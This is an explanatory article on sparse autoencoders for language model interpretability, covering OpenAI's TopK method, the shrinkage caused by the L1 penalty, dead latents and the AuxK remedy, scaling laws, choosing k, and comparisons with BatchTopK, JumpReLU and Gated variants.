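# OpenAI's TopK sparse autoencoders and their use in interpretability research

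## What a sparse autoencoder does and why the L1 penalty causes trouble

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Earlier versions kept the number of items low by penalizing their total strength during training (the L1 penalty). In June 2024 OpenAI replaced that penalty with the TopK rule, which keeps the k strongest items and discards the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used the rule to train a dictionary of 16 million items on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). OpenAI hopes that a readable dictionary will help people monitor and steer language models, and eventually judge whether they are safe (*Extracting concepts from GPT‑4*, 2024).

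### From neurons to a dictionary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, this vector has 768 entries. Later layers compute from these numbers, so understanding what the model represents about a passage requires interpreting them.

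The obvious approach, reading these numbers one at a time, often fails. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of a single artificial neuron, and researchers can collect the texts on which that neuron responds most. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

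A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature here means a property that the language model represents internally, such as "this text is in Korean". A model with more features than neurons can represent each feature as a separate direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. Because there are more directions than neurons, the patterns must overlap, but the overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at once.

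Bricken's team tried to prevent the mixing by training language models in which very few neurons fire at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training for next-token prediction therefore favors a neuron that fires for two features.

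The remaining option is to decompose the activation vectors after training. The aim is to write each vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary with many more directions than the vector has entries. In general the weights are not unique, since 768 numbers cannot determine 100,000 weights. They can be recovered only if nearly all of them are zero, so the method requires sparsity.

A latent is one unit of the autoencoder's hidden layer, with its own direction in the dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent captures one feature, but training doesn't guarantee it. (Many papers, including Anthropic's, use "feature" for both the latent and what it captures.) In a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active,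 and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. They chose this latent because it was easy to check, so the example shows that clean latents exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

### The baseline autoencoder and its loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let $n$ be the number of latents, with $n$ much larger than $d$. The baseline that Gao and colleagues set out to improve on comes from Anthropic's 2023 work:

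$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the vector, then multiplies the result by the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a direction associated with one latent, and the multiplication measures how strongly the shifted vector points in that direction. Adding the bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ gives each latent's pre-activation. The ReLU function turns negative pre-activations into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and a latent with a positive value counts as active.

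The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the dictionary direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by its direction, sums the results and adds the offset back to get the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, where $\lambda$ is a coefficient that the researcher picks and $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' values, since no latent is negative. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with so many latents could copy its input by using a large share of them at once, and the individual directions might not mean anything.

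Researchers actually want to keep L0 small. L0 is the number of active latents on a token, and they usually report its average over many tokens. If four latents have the values 0, 3, 0 and 0.5, then L0 is 2 and the L1 norm is 3.5.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot minimise L0 directly. It calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. But L0 is a count, so if the 0.5 falls to 0.4, the count is still 2; it changes only when the value reaches zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write L0 as a sum of step functions, which are flat everywhere except at the jump, so an L0 penalty provides no useful gradient for training. Trying every possible set of active latents is also impractical. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse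 Autoencoders*, class the exact problem as NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

The L1 norm does have a slope. Lowering an activation from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the penalty by $0.1\lambda$, and the penalty pushes small values down as strongly as large ones, so a latent that contributes little to the reconstruction goes to zero. This works reasonably well as a stand-in for L0. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used an L1 penalty and found latents in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The difficulty is that the L1 penalty grows with the strength of a latent, whereas L0 only counts whether it is active.

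### Shrinkage

Take one latent whose direction has length 1, and an input whose true value is 1. If the latent takes the value $f$, the loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(1 - f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the autoencoder returns 0.5 where the true value is 1. Returning 1 gives a loss of 1 (no error, full penalty), whereas returning 0.5 gives a loss of 0.75 (0.25 from the error and 0.5 from the penalty). Longer training does not help, because the loss is lowest at 0.5.

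For a true strength $g$, the same calculation gives $g - \lambda/2$. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so weak latents lose the largest share of their value. With $\lambda = 1$, a true value of 10 comes out as 9.5, a true value of 1 comes out as 0.5, and anything below 0.5 becomes 0. Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1990s from Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) still gives it as the reason the values of L1 latents understate how strongly a feature is present.

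Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, found shrinkage in real autoencoders, training one on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open model. In five layers the rebuilt vectors had on average between 84% and 89% of the original length; in the last layer they had over 99%. Shrinkage probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since an autoencoder that misses some features also returns vectors that are too short. They then tested for shrinkage more directly by freezing the encoder, so that the same latents fired as before, and retraining the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent without the penalty. Reconstruction error fell by about 9%. Replacing the original vectors with rebuilt ones makes the language model worse at predicting text, and this damage, measured as perplexity, fell by about 24%.

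In this experiment, frequently active latents needed more correction, contrary to the simple example, whose formula has no term for how often a latent fires. The 2,048 overlapping directions in each of these dictionaries evidently do not behave like one latent on its own.

In a related check, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, and searched for the latent values that would best rebuild each vector. For the L1-trained autoencoders, the best values were on average higher than the ones the encoder had given, as shrinkage predicts. The values from TopK autoencoders showed no such bias. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in quality between the two kinds, so L1 must also do some harm that rescaling cannot undo. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the penalty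 also distorts the directions the autoencoder learns, which might explain the rest of the gap.

They argue that the baseline encoder has to decide which latents are active and estimate how strong they are, and that the penalty is useful only for the first job. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders separate the two jobs, while TopK drops the penalty altogether. Chaudhry's team attributes the trouble to penalizing every latent at the same rate, and argues for keeping L1 but giving each latent its own weight, which becomes small for latents in steady use.

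Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders. They tried to avoid it with a penalty based on the tanh function, which improved their usual measures but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify. This result is a reason to be cautious about judging a remedy by such measures.

### Choosing lambda

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty, but the number of active latents at a given strength depends on the data. A researcher who wants 50 active latents per token has to train an autoencoder, count the active latents, adjust $\lambda$ and train again. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) has figures for autoencoders with 131,072 latents at three places in two small models. The MLP is the part of a layer that contains the neurons, and the residual stream is the running total that each layer reads and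 adds to.

| λ | L0, MLP of a one-layer model | L0, MLP in a four-layer model | L0, residual stream of the four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 264 | 82 |
| 5 | 39 | 70 | 33 |
| 10 | 20 | 26 | 9 |

The team had rescaled the activation vectors so that $\lambda$ values would be comparable across models of different sizes, but $\lambda = 5$ still produced anywhere from 33 to 70 active latents.

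A fair comparison of methods has to hold L0 fixed, because an autoencoder that uses more latents per token will normally reconstruct the vector better. In the residual stream column, going from 82 active latents to 9 raised the error from about 10% to about 25% of the error from always guessing the mean. L1 makes it hard to hold L0 fixed. Anthropic mentions cases in which training for twice as long with half the latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 norm by less than 1% while L0 fell by 30%. To compare TopK with other designs at exactly 128 active latents, Gao's team had to estimate the other designs' results by interpolating between runs with L0 above and below 128.

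With TopK, the researcher directly sets the number of active latents per input, but neither TopK nor the L1 penalty provides a principle for choosing that number.

### The rescaling loophole

A latent's contribution to the rebuilt vector is its value times its direction, which is a column of the decoder. A value of 2 on a column of length 1 contributes as much as a value of 0.002 on a column of length 1,000, but the L1 penalty is a thousand times smaller in the second case. Unless something prevents it, training can push the penalty towards zero by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, without making the latents any sparser.

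The usual fix is to force every column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ to have length 1, as Bricken and colleagues did. They first reset the lengths after every training step, but this undid part of each update, so the gradients used by Adam, the algorithm that computes the updates, did not match the actual changes to the weights. They got a small improvement when they removed, before each step, the part of the gradient that would change a column's length.

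By April 2024 Anthropic had dropped the constraint and instead multiplied each latent's value by the length of its column inside the penalty, so that lengthening a column no longer lowered the penalty. The team believed this was the most important of its changes since 2023. Both the constraint and the new penalty fully solve this problem, which makes it the least serious of the problems L1 causes. Neither reduces shrinkage, which Anthropic's update still lists as something to improve.

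### Dead latents

In large dictionaries, some latents also stop firing during training and never start again, a problem separate from the bias of L1. Gao and colleagues follow Anthropic in calling a latent dead if it has not fired on any of 10 million tokens.

The ReLU helps explain why dead latents stay dead. Once a latent's pre-activation is negative on every input, its value is always zero, and small changes to its encoder weights don't affect that value. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, so training cannot revive the latent.

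Dead latents become much more common as autoencoders get larger. In its April 2024 update, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. A month later, Templeton and colleagues published results for three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet with essentially the same recipe. About 2% of latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest, which became the standard example of the problem, had only about 12 million live latents. It was eight times the size of the 4 million latent autoencoder but had only a little over four times as many live latents.

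Dead latents waste computing power, since the compute needed for training grows with the total number of latents, and they limit what the dictionary covers. Templeton's team found that whether a dictionary had a latent for a given chemical element, city, animal or food depended on how often the word appeared in the training text, and that the frequency cut-off changed with the number of live latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

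Reducing the bias of L1 does not by itself prevent dead latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports tests on Pythia-160M with p-annealing, a method that gradually changes the L1 penalty into something closer to L0. P-annealing alone left roughly 27% of a 4,096-latent dictionary dead, and the share fell almost to zero only when the researchers also kept each latent's encoder and decoder directions aligned. OpenAI also needed separate measures against dead latents. Gao's team saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures. In their 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4, 7% were dead when they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss to revive dead latents.

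## How to train a TopK autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), for autoencoders that learn from images. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later worked out how to train TopK autoencoders with millions of latents on language model activations (ICLR 2025).

### Preparing the activation vectors

The training data are activation vectors, which researchers collect by running the language model over ordinary text. Gao's team took them from the residual stream, five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialized for predicting the next token. Their early autoencoders for the last layer of GPT-2 small were worse than those for layer 8. The team used passages of only 64 tokens and lists this as a limitation, because GPT-4's most interesting behavior may need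 more context.

OpenAI's researchers subtracted the mean of each vector's entries from that vector, then divided the result by its length so that every input had length 1. The loss uses squared errors, so a vector ten times as long as another adds a hundred times as much to the loss at the same relative error. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector for the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as the others. Without the scaling, these first tokens would have far too much influence on training.

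In the practical guide *Training SAEs*, Stevens (2025) instead recommends rescaling the data so that the average vector length is $\sqrt{d}$, which leaves long vectors longer than short ones. He does not subtract the mean, because the autoencoder can learn it as part of its offset.

### The encoder and the loss

The encoder is

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder is the same as in the baseline, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone:

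$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

There is no sparsity term and so no $\lambda$ to tune.

Suppose an autoencoder has five latents with pre-activations 2.1, 0.3, 1.4, −0.5 and 0.9, and k = 2. TopK keeps the two largest values unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which gives 2.1, 0, 1.4, 0 and 0. A ReLU would have left four latents active. The decoder then adds 2.1 times the first latent's direction to 1.4 times the third's. The loss has no term that penalizes the size of these two activations.

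The gradient flows back only through the two latents that TopK kept. The selection has no useful gradient, but it still changes during training. If an active latent makes the reconstruction worse, updates lower its pre-activation on similar inputs until another latent overtakes it. Stevens implements TopK in a few lines of code that find the positions of the k largest values, build a mask of ones and zeros, and multiply the values by the mask.

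The equation no longer includes the encoder bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. Gao and colleagues found that leaving it out did not change the final error, though training converged slightly more slowly. Their code also applies a ReLU after TopK, in case fewer than k pre-activations are positive. This made no visible difference, because the k largest are almost always positive. They still reset every decoder column to length 1 after each step. Without an L1 penalty, the reset isn't needed to stop the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder columns, but it lowered the error slightly.

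When the team checked for shrinkage, TopK's values showed no downward bias, but they were not optimal. Holding the decoder fixed and re-optimizing the active values noticeably reduced reconstruction error and improved next-token prediction for both TopK and L1 autoencoders, though it changed TopK's values less. The original values are probably suboptimal because the encoder computes each one separately, in a single multiplication, and cannot correct for overlap between the directions of the active latents.

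### Keeping latents alive

TopK does not prevent dead latents, although OpenAI presented it together with a large drop in their number. In the example above, the latent at 0.9 gets no update from that token, although a ReLU would have counted it as active. A latent that is never among the k largest gets no update from the main loss. Makhzani and Frey had already found that a low k leaves some hidden units dead, so they started training at k = 100 and lowered it to 15.

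Without remedies, up to 90% of latents were dead in OpenAI's TopK autoencoders, in tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small at k = 32. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in dead latents to two additions, tied initialization and an auxiliary loss called AuxK. Their ReLU baselines had about as many dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer. On GPT-2 small, they gave the baselines' dead latents new weights four times per run, a method called resampling. On GPT-4, they instead increased the baselines' L1 penalty gradually at the start of training.

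In tied initialization, the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. The researcher draws a random vector of length 1 for each decoder column and copies it to the matching encoder row, so each latent initially detects the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the two directions were unrelated, an active latent would usually add something the input did not contain, and training would push its value down, which is probably how many latents die. OpenAI ties the directions only at the start, and training can then move them apart. Tying them at the start also reduced the reconstruction error substantially. Stevens ties them too, but starts from a blend of real activation vectors and random noise, so that the latents start close to the data.

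AuxK gives dead latents a gradient. It works as follows:

1. Keep a count of how many tokens have passed since each latent last fired, and flag those silent for 10 million tokens as dead.
2. Run the autoencoder as usual and compute the error it leaves, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Among the dead latents only, keep the 512 with the largest pre-activations.
4. Pass these through the ordinary decoder to get $\hat{e}$, a prediction of the error.
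5. Train on the combined loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$, with $\alpha = 1/32$.

The AuxK term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live latents miss. Once a dead latent is among the k largest on some token, it contributes to the main reconstruction again. AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute because the main pass already calculates the dead latents' pre-activations, which is the step that takes the most compute.

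The number 512 is a power of two close to half the length of GPT-2 small's activation vector, and training is not very sensitive to it or to $\alpha$. Gao's team normalize the AuxK error separately for each token because its scale changes during training. In very large runs, the AuxK loss was occasionally an invalid number, so they set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. The GPT-4 autoencoder used both and ended with 7% of its latents dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary, though the two also differ in many other ways.

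Researchers still use AuxK. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input, and picks the strongest dead latents from all layers at once. However, AuxK does not always prevent dead latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, they increased at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK autoencoders, which distribute the active latents across a batch. They increased more in a Matryoshka version, which trains nested dictionaries of growing size. Most of these latents still fired, though rarely, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

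### Optimizer, learning rate and training length

Gao and colleagues trained with Adam at a constant learning rate, on batches of 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier work. Larger batches are easier to split across many processors, and with suitable settings they did not change the error at convergence. Since only k latents are active on a token, most of the matrix multiplications can skip the zeros. Only the encoder's forward pass has to compute every latent, so skipping the zeros can in theory cut computation by up to a factor of six. For GPT-4, the team also had to cap the size of the gradients because training was otherwise unstable at higher learning rates.

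The largest learning rate at which training converges is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large needs half the learning rate. OpenAI's team searched for the best rate on small autoencoders and extrapolated to large ones. They saw no consistent benefit from lowering the rate during a run, although doing so tended to reduce dead latents. Stevens raises the rate gradually at the start and then lowers it to zero.

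Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, so doubling the dictionary takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. This slower-than-linear growth can't continue forever, because each latent receives less training as the dictionary grows. Training can instead stop before convergence, at the lowest error reachable with a fixed amount of compute. This takes less compute, and the best learning rate is about four times higher. Gao's team consider that criterion hard to justify, because the purpose of training is to produce latents, not reconstructions. They would ideally stop somewhere between that point and convergence.

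### Choosing the size of the dictionary

The reconstruction error falls predictably as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4 autoencoders trained to convergence, Gao and colleagues fitted this law, where $L$ is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second does not depend on $n$, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents.

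Take k = 32. With 131,072 latents, the first term is about 0.22 and the second about 0.20, for a total of 0.42. With 16.8 million latents, the first term falls to 0.10 and the second stays at 0.20, for a total of 0.30. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Latents | Predicted error, k = 32 | Predicted error, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
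| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The autoencoder in the third row has 128 times as many latents as the one in the first. By the $n^{0.65}$ rule, training it takes about 23 times as many tokens, and so roughly 3,000 times the compute. OpenAI did not have enough compute to train its largest autoencoder to convergence, so the 0.30 is a prediction. The law holds only while k is small compared with the length of the activation vector. For a fixed k, larger language models need more latents to reach the same error.

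The irreducible part surprised the team, since a large enough autoencoder could in principle rebuild its inputs perfectly. They suspect that activation vectors contain some unstructured noise, which extra latents do very little to capture. When they trained on pure random noise with 768 entries per vector, the error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for real vectors from GPT-2 small.

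A steady fall in the error doesn't prove that the added latents capture new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model what happens when some features are multi-dimensional, such as a property that varies around a circle. An autoencoder can keep lowering its error by using more and more latents to cover one such feature, and may end up representing far fewer features than it has latents. Their discussion of whether real autoencoders behave this way is only preliminary.

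### Choosing k

Reconstruction error is not enough to choose k, because a higher k nearly always lowers it. One sign that k is too high is that many latents fire on a large share of tokens. Gao and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, from about k = 256 and especially at k = 512. Such an autoencoder is largely no longer sparse, and its latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

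The harm from setting k too low is harder to see. Suppose two features, each of strength 1 and at right angles, are both present on a token, but only one latent is available for them. A latent that matches one feature exactly leaves a squared error of 1, while a latent that points halfway between them leaves none. If the features occur together often enough, training will favor the mixture, just as next-token training favors polysemantic neurons.

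Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this by training BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 18, some latents were wrong but many were still correct. They also built an autoencoder with the 50 correct directions and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with the wrong directions, so comparing the two by reconstruction error would favor the wrong directions.

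They propose choosing the L0 at which the decoder directions are least similar to one another, averaged over all pairs. This doesn't require knowing the true features. It relies on the fact that latents that mix features have components in common, which makes their directions more alike. On the artificial data, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2b, an open model from Google, the L0 they chose this way matched the one that gave the best results at detecting known concepts with a few latents. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use have too low an L0. The artificial data are sums of fixed directions by design, and a real language model may have no single correct L0, but the result is a good reason not to pick a very low k just because it looks cleaner.

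If the right L0 (the average number of latents active per input) is uncertain, it is safer to start training with a high value and lower it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

### Changing k after training

A researcher may want a few latents per token for interpretation and more for accurate reconstruction. Ideally, one autoencoder would serve both purposes, with each additional latent, from strongest to weakest, improving the reconstruction. Gao's team tested this by changing k after training. The error fell as k rose to its training value and kept falling slightly beyond it, as Makhzani and Frey had also seen. At higher values of k, the error became substantially worse, though the language model's predictions worsened less. The team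 describes this as a kind of overfitting to k. During training, the decoder uses only the top k latents for each token, so training doesn't adjust the values of the weaker ones to improve the reconstruction.

Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the losses for two values of k, for example $\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$. This was enough to make the error fall steadily over the whole range they tested. The cost is a slightly higher error at k itself than plain TopK achieves. (These experiments are in the 2024 version of the paper but not in the one published at ICLR.)

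In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to every k up to 128. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, adds the active latents one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and averages the reconstruction error after each addition. On Gemma-2 2B, a single autoencoder with 65,536 latents matched or beat TopK autoencoders trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for their own fast version of TopK. If this holds for other models, there is little reason to accept Multi-TopK's loss of accuracy, but they tested only one model.

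Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold after training runs into the same problem. Every latent above the threshold counts as active, so the number of active latents can differ between tokens. Gao and colleagues found that a threshold worked as well as TopK as long as the average number of active latents was below the training k. When the average was higher, the error was greater than with TopK at the same L0, but Multi-TopK almost eliminated the difference. At the training k itself, switching to a threshold seems to make reconstruction only slightly worse. When Balagansky and colleagues tested this at an L0 of 64, the share of variance the autoencoder explained fell from 85.8% to 85.1%.

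### The same k for every token

TopK activates exactly k latents on every token, however much there is to represent. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and would rather fix the average number than the number for each token. Their results support this view. Tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, which they think is because the model represents more features there. In GPT-2 small, the two latents that fired most often tracked a token's position in its passage. They were active on roughly 35% and 40% of tokens, and the team suspects that TopK zeroed out weaker activations on other tokens.

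## Choosing between TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU

### BatchTopK fixes the average

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) fixed the average number of active latents per token and let the number on each token vary. For a batch of $B$ tokens, the encoder keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero.

Take k = 2 and a batch of two tokens with four latents:

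| | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token 2 | 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.4 | 1.5 |

TopK drops a value of 3 on the first token and keeps a value of 0.4 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values, so the first token has three active latents and the second has one. Suppose the latents' directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each pre-activation equals the true strength of its feature. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the dropped values, which is 9.14 for TopK and 0.30 for BatchTopK.

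The drawback is that a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. If the batch contained a second copy of token 1, BatchTopK would keep 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and token 2 would have no active latents. Bussmann's team therefore use a fixed threshold after training. They find the smallest value BatchTopK keeps in each of several batches (1.5 in the example) and set the threshold to the average. A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation exceeds the threshold. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same two-stage procedure.

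The rest of the training is the same as for TopK, including AuxK. In one trained autoencoder, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were start-of-text markers, where the activation vector contains little information.

### JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent

BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead train a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent. The JumpReLU function sets pre-activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

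Suppose a latent's pre-activation is between 2 and 3 when its feature is present, and between −0.5 and 0.5 when it is absent. A ReLU lets through the false positives above 0. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 removes them, but also lowers the true values by 0.5. A threshold of 1 removes them and leaves the true values unchanged.

The training loss penalizes L0 itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

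On a single token, this loss gives no useful gradient for the threshold. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly, since a slightly higher threshold switches the latent off on slightly more tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of this average:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

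Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens at the threshold. Switching the latent off on such a token adds an error of $I_i$ and removes a penalty of $\lambda$. Training raises the threshold when $I_i$ is below $\lambda$ and lowers it when $I_i$ is above $\lambda$.

For a single latent whose direction has length 1, setting a value $g$ to zero adds an error of $g^2$, so the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, values below 1 become zero and a true value of 10 stays at 10, whereas the L1 penalty reduced it to 9.5.

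In practice, the slope has to be estimated from a limited batch. The team use a straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the real step function but the gradient with an artificial derivative. Only tokens whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold contribute to the gradient, and each contributes $(I_i - \lambda)/\varepsilon$. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, and one that is too wide biases it. DeepMind's researchers found that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ worked well across models and layers once they had rescaled the activation vectors.

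The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train purely to reduce the reconstruction error, as in TopK.

### Gated uses two encoders

In their earlier work on Gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the L1 penalty but applied it only to the choice of active latents:

$$z = \mathbb{1}[W_{\mathrm{gate}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{mag}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}})$$

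The first factor, the gate, is 1 for latents that count as active and 0 for the rest. The second estimates how strong each latent is, and $\odot$ multiplies the two, latent by latent. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{mag}}$ is a rescaled copy of the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, which avoids doubling the size of the encoder and adds only two extra parameters per latent.

The gate is a step function, so it passes no gradient back to $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$. The loss therefore has three terms:

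1. The ordinary reconstruction error, which trains the strengths and the decoder.
2. An L1 penalty on the positive pre-activations of the gate, which pushes latents to switch off.
3. An auxiliary reconstruction error, with the gate's positive pre-activations in place of the latents' values. It stops the penalty from switching off latents that the reconstruction needs.

The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the values that the L1 penalty has shrunk do not distort the dictionary directions. It requires a second decoder pass, which adds 50% to the compute of a training step. Total training time usually increases by much less, because producing or loading the activation vectors takes much of that time.

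In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as L1 baselines for similar reconstruction quality. The baselines had 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute that gated autoencoders use.

### All four are thresholds

With the shared weights, a Gated encoder is a JumpReLU encoder. If the rows of $W_{\mathrm{mag}}$ are $e^{r}$ times those of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$, the gate opens exactly when the strength pre-activation exceeds $b_{\mathrm{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\mathrm{gate}}$. TopK also applies a threshold, but its threshold changes from token to token. In the example above, it lies between 3 and 4 for the first token and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the second.

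| Method | Where one threshold applies | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | All latents on one token | The k largest pre-activations on that token |
| BatchTopK | All latents in one batch; after training, all latents on all tokens | The largest pre-activations in the batch; after training, an average over batches |
| JumpReLU | One latent on all tokens | The L0 penalty |
| Gated | One latent on all tokens | The L1 penalty and the auxiliary loss |

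*AbsTopK* (2025) derives ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK from one step of a standard algorithm for minimizing an error plus a sparsity penalty. JumpReLU corresponds to a penalty on L0, TopK to a limit on L0, and ReLU to an L1 penalty whose weight goes to zero.

Giving each latent its own threshold has one theoretical advantage, though it may not matter in practice. Under JumpReLU, a latent whose feature is always weak can have a low threshold, whereas under TopK and BatchTopK it has to compete with stronger latents.

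### What the head-to-head tests found

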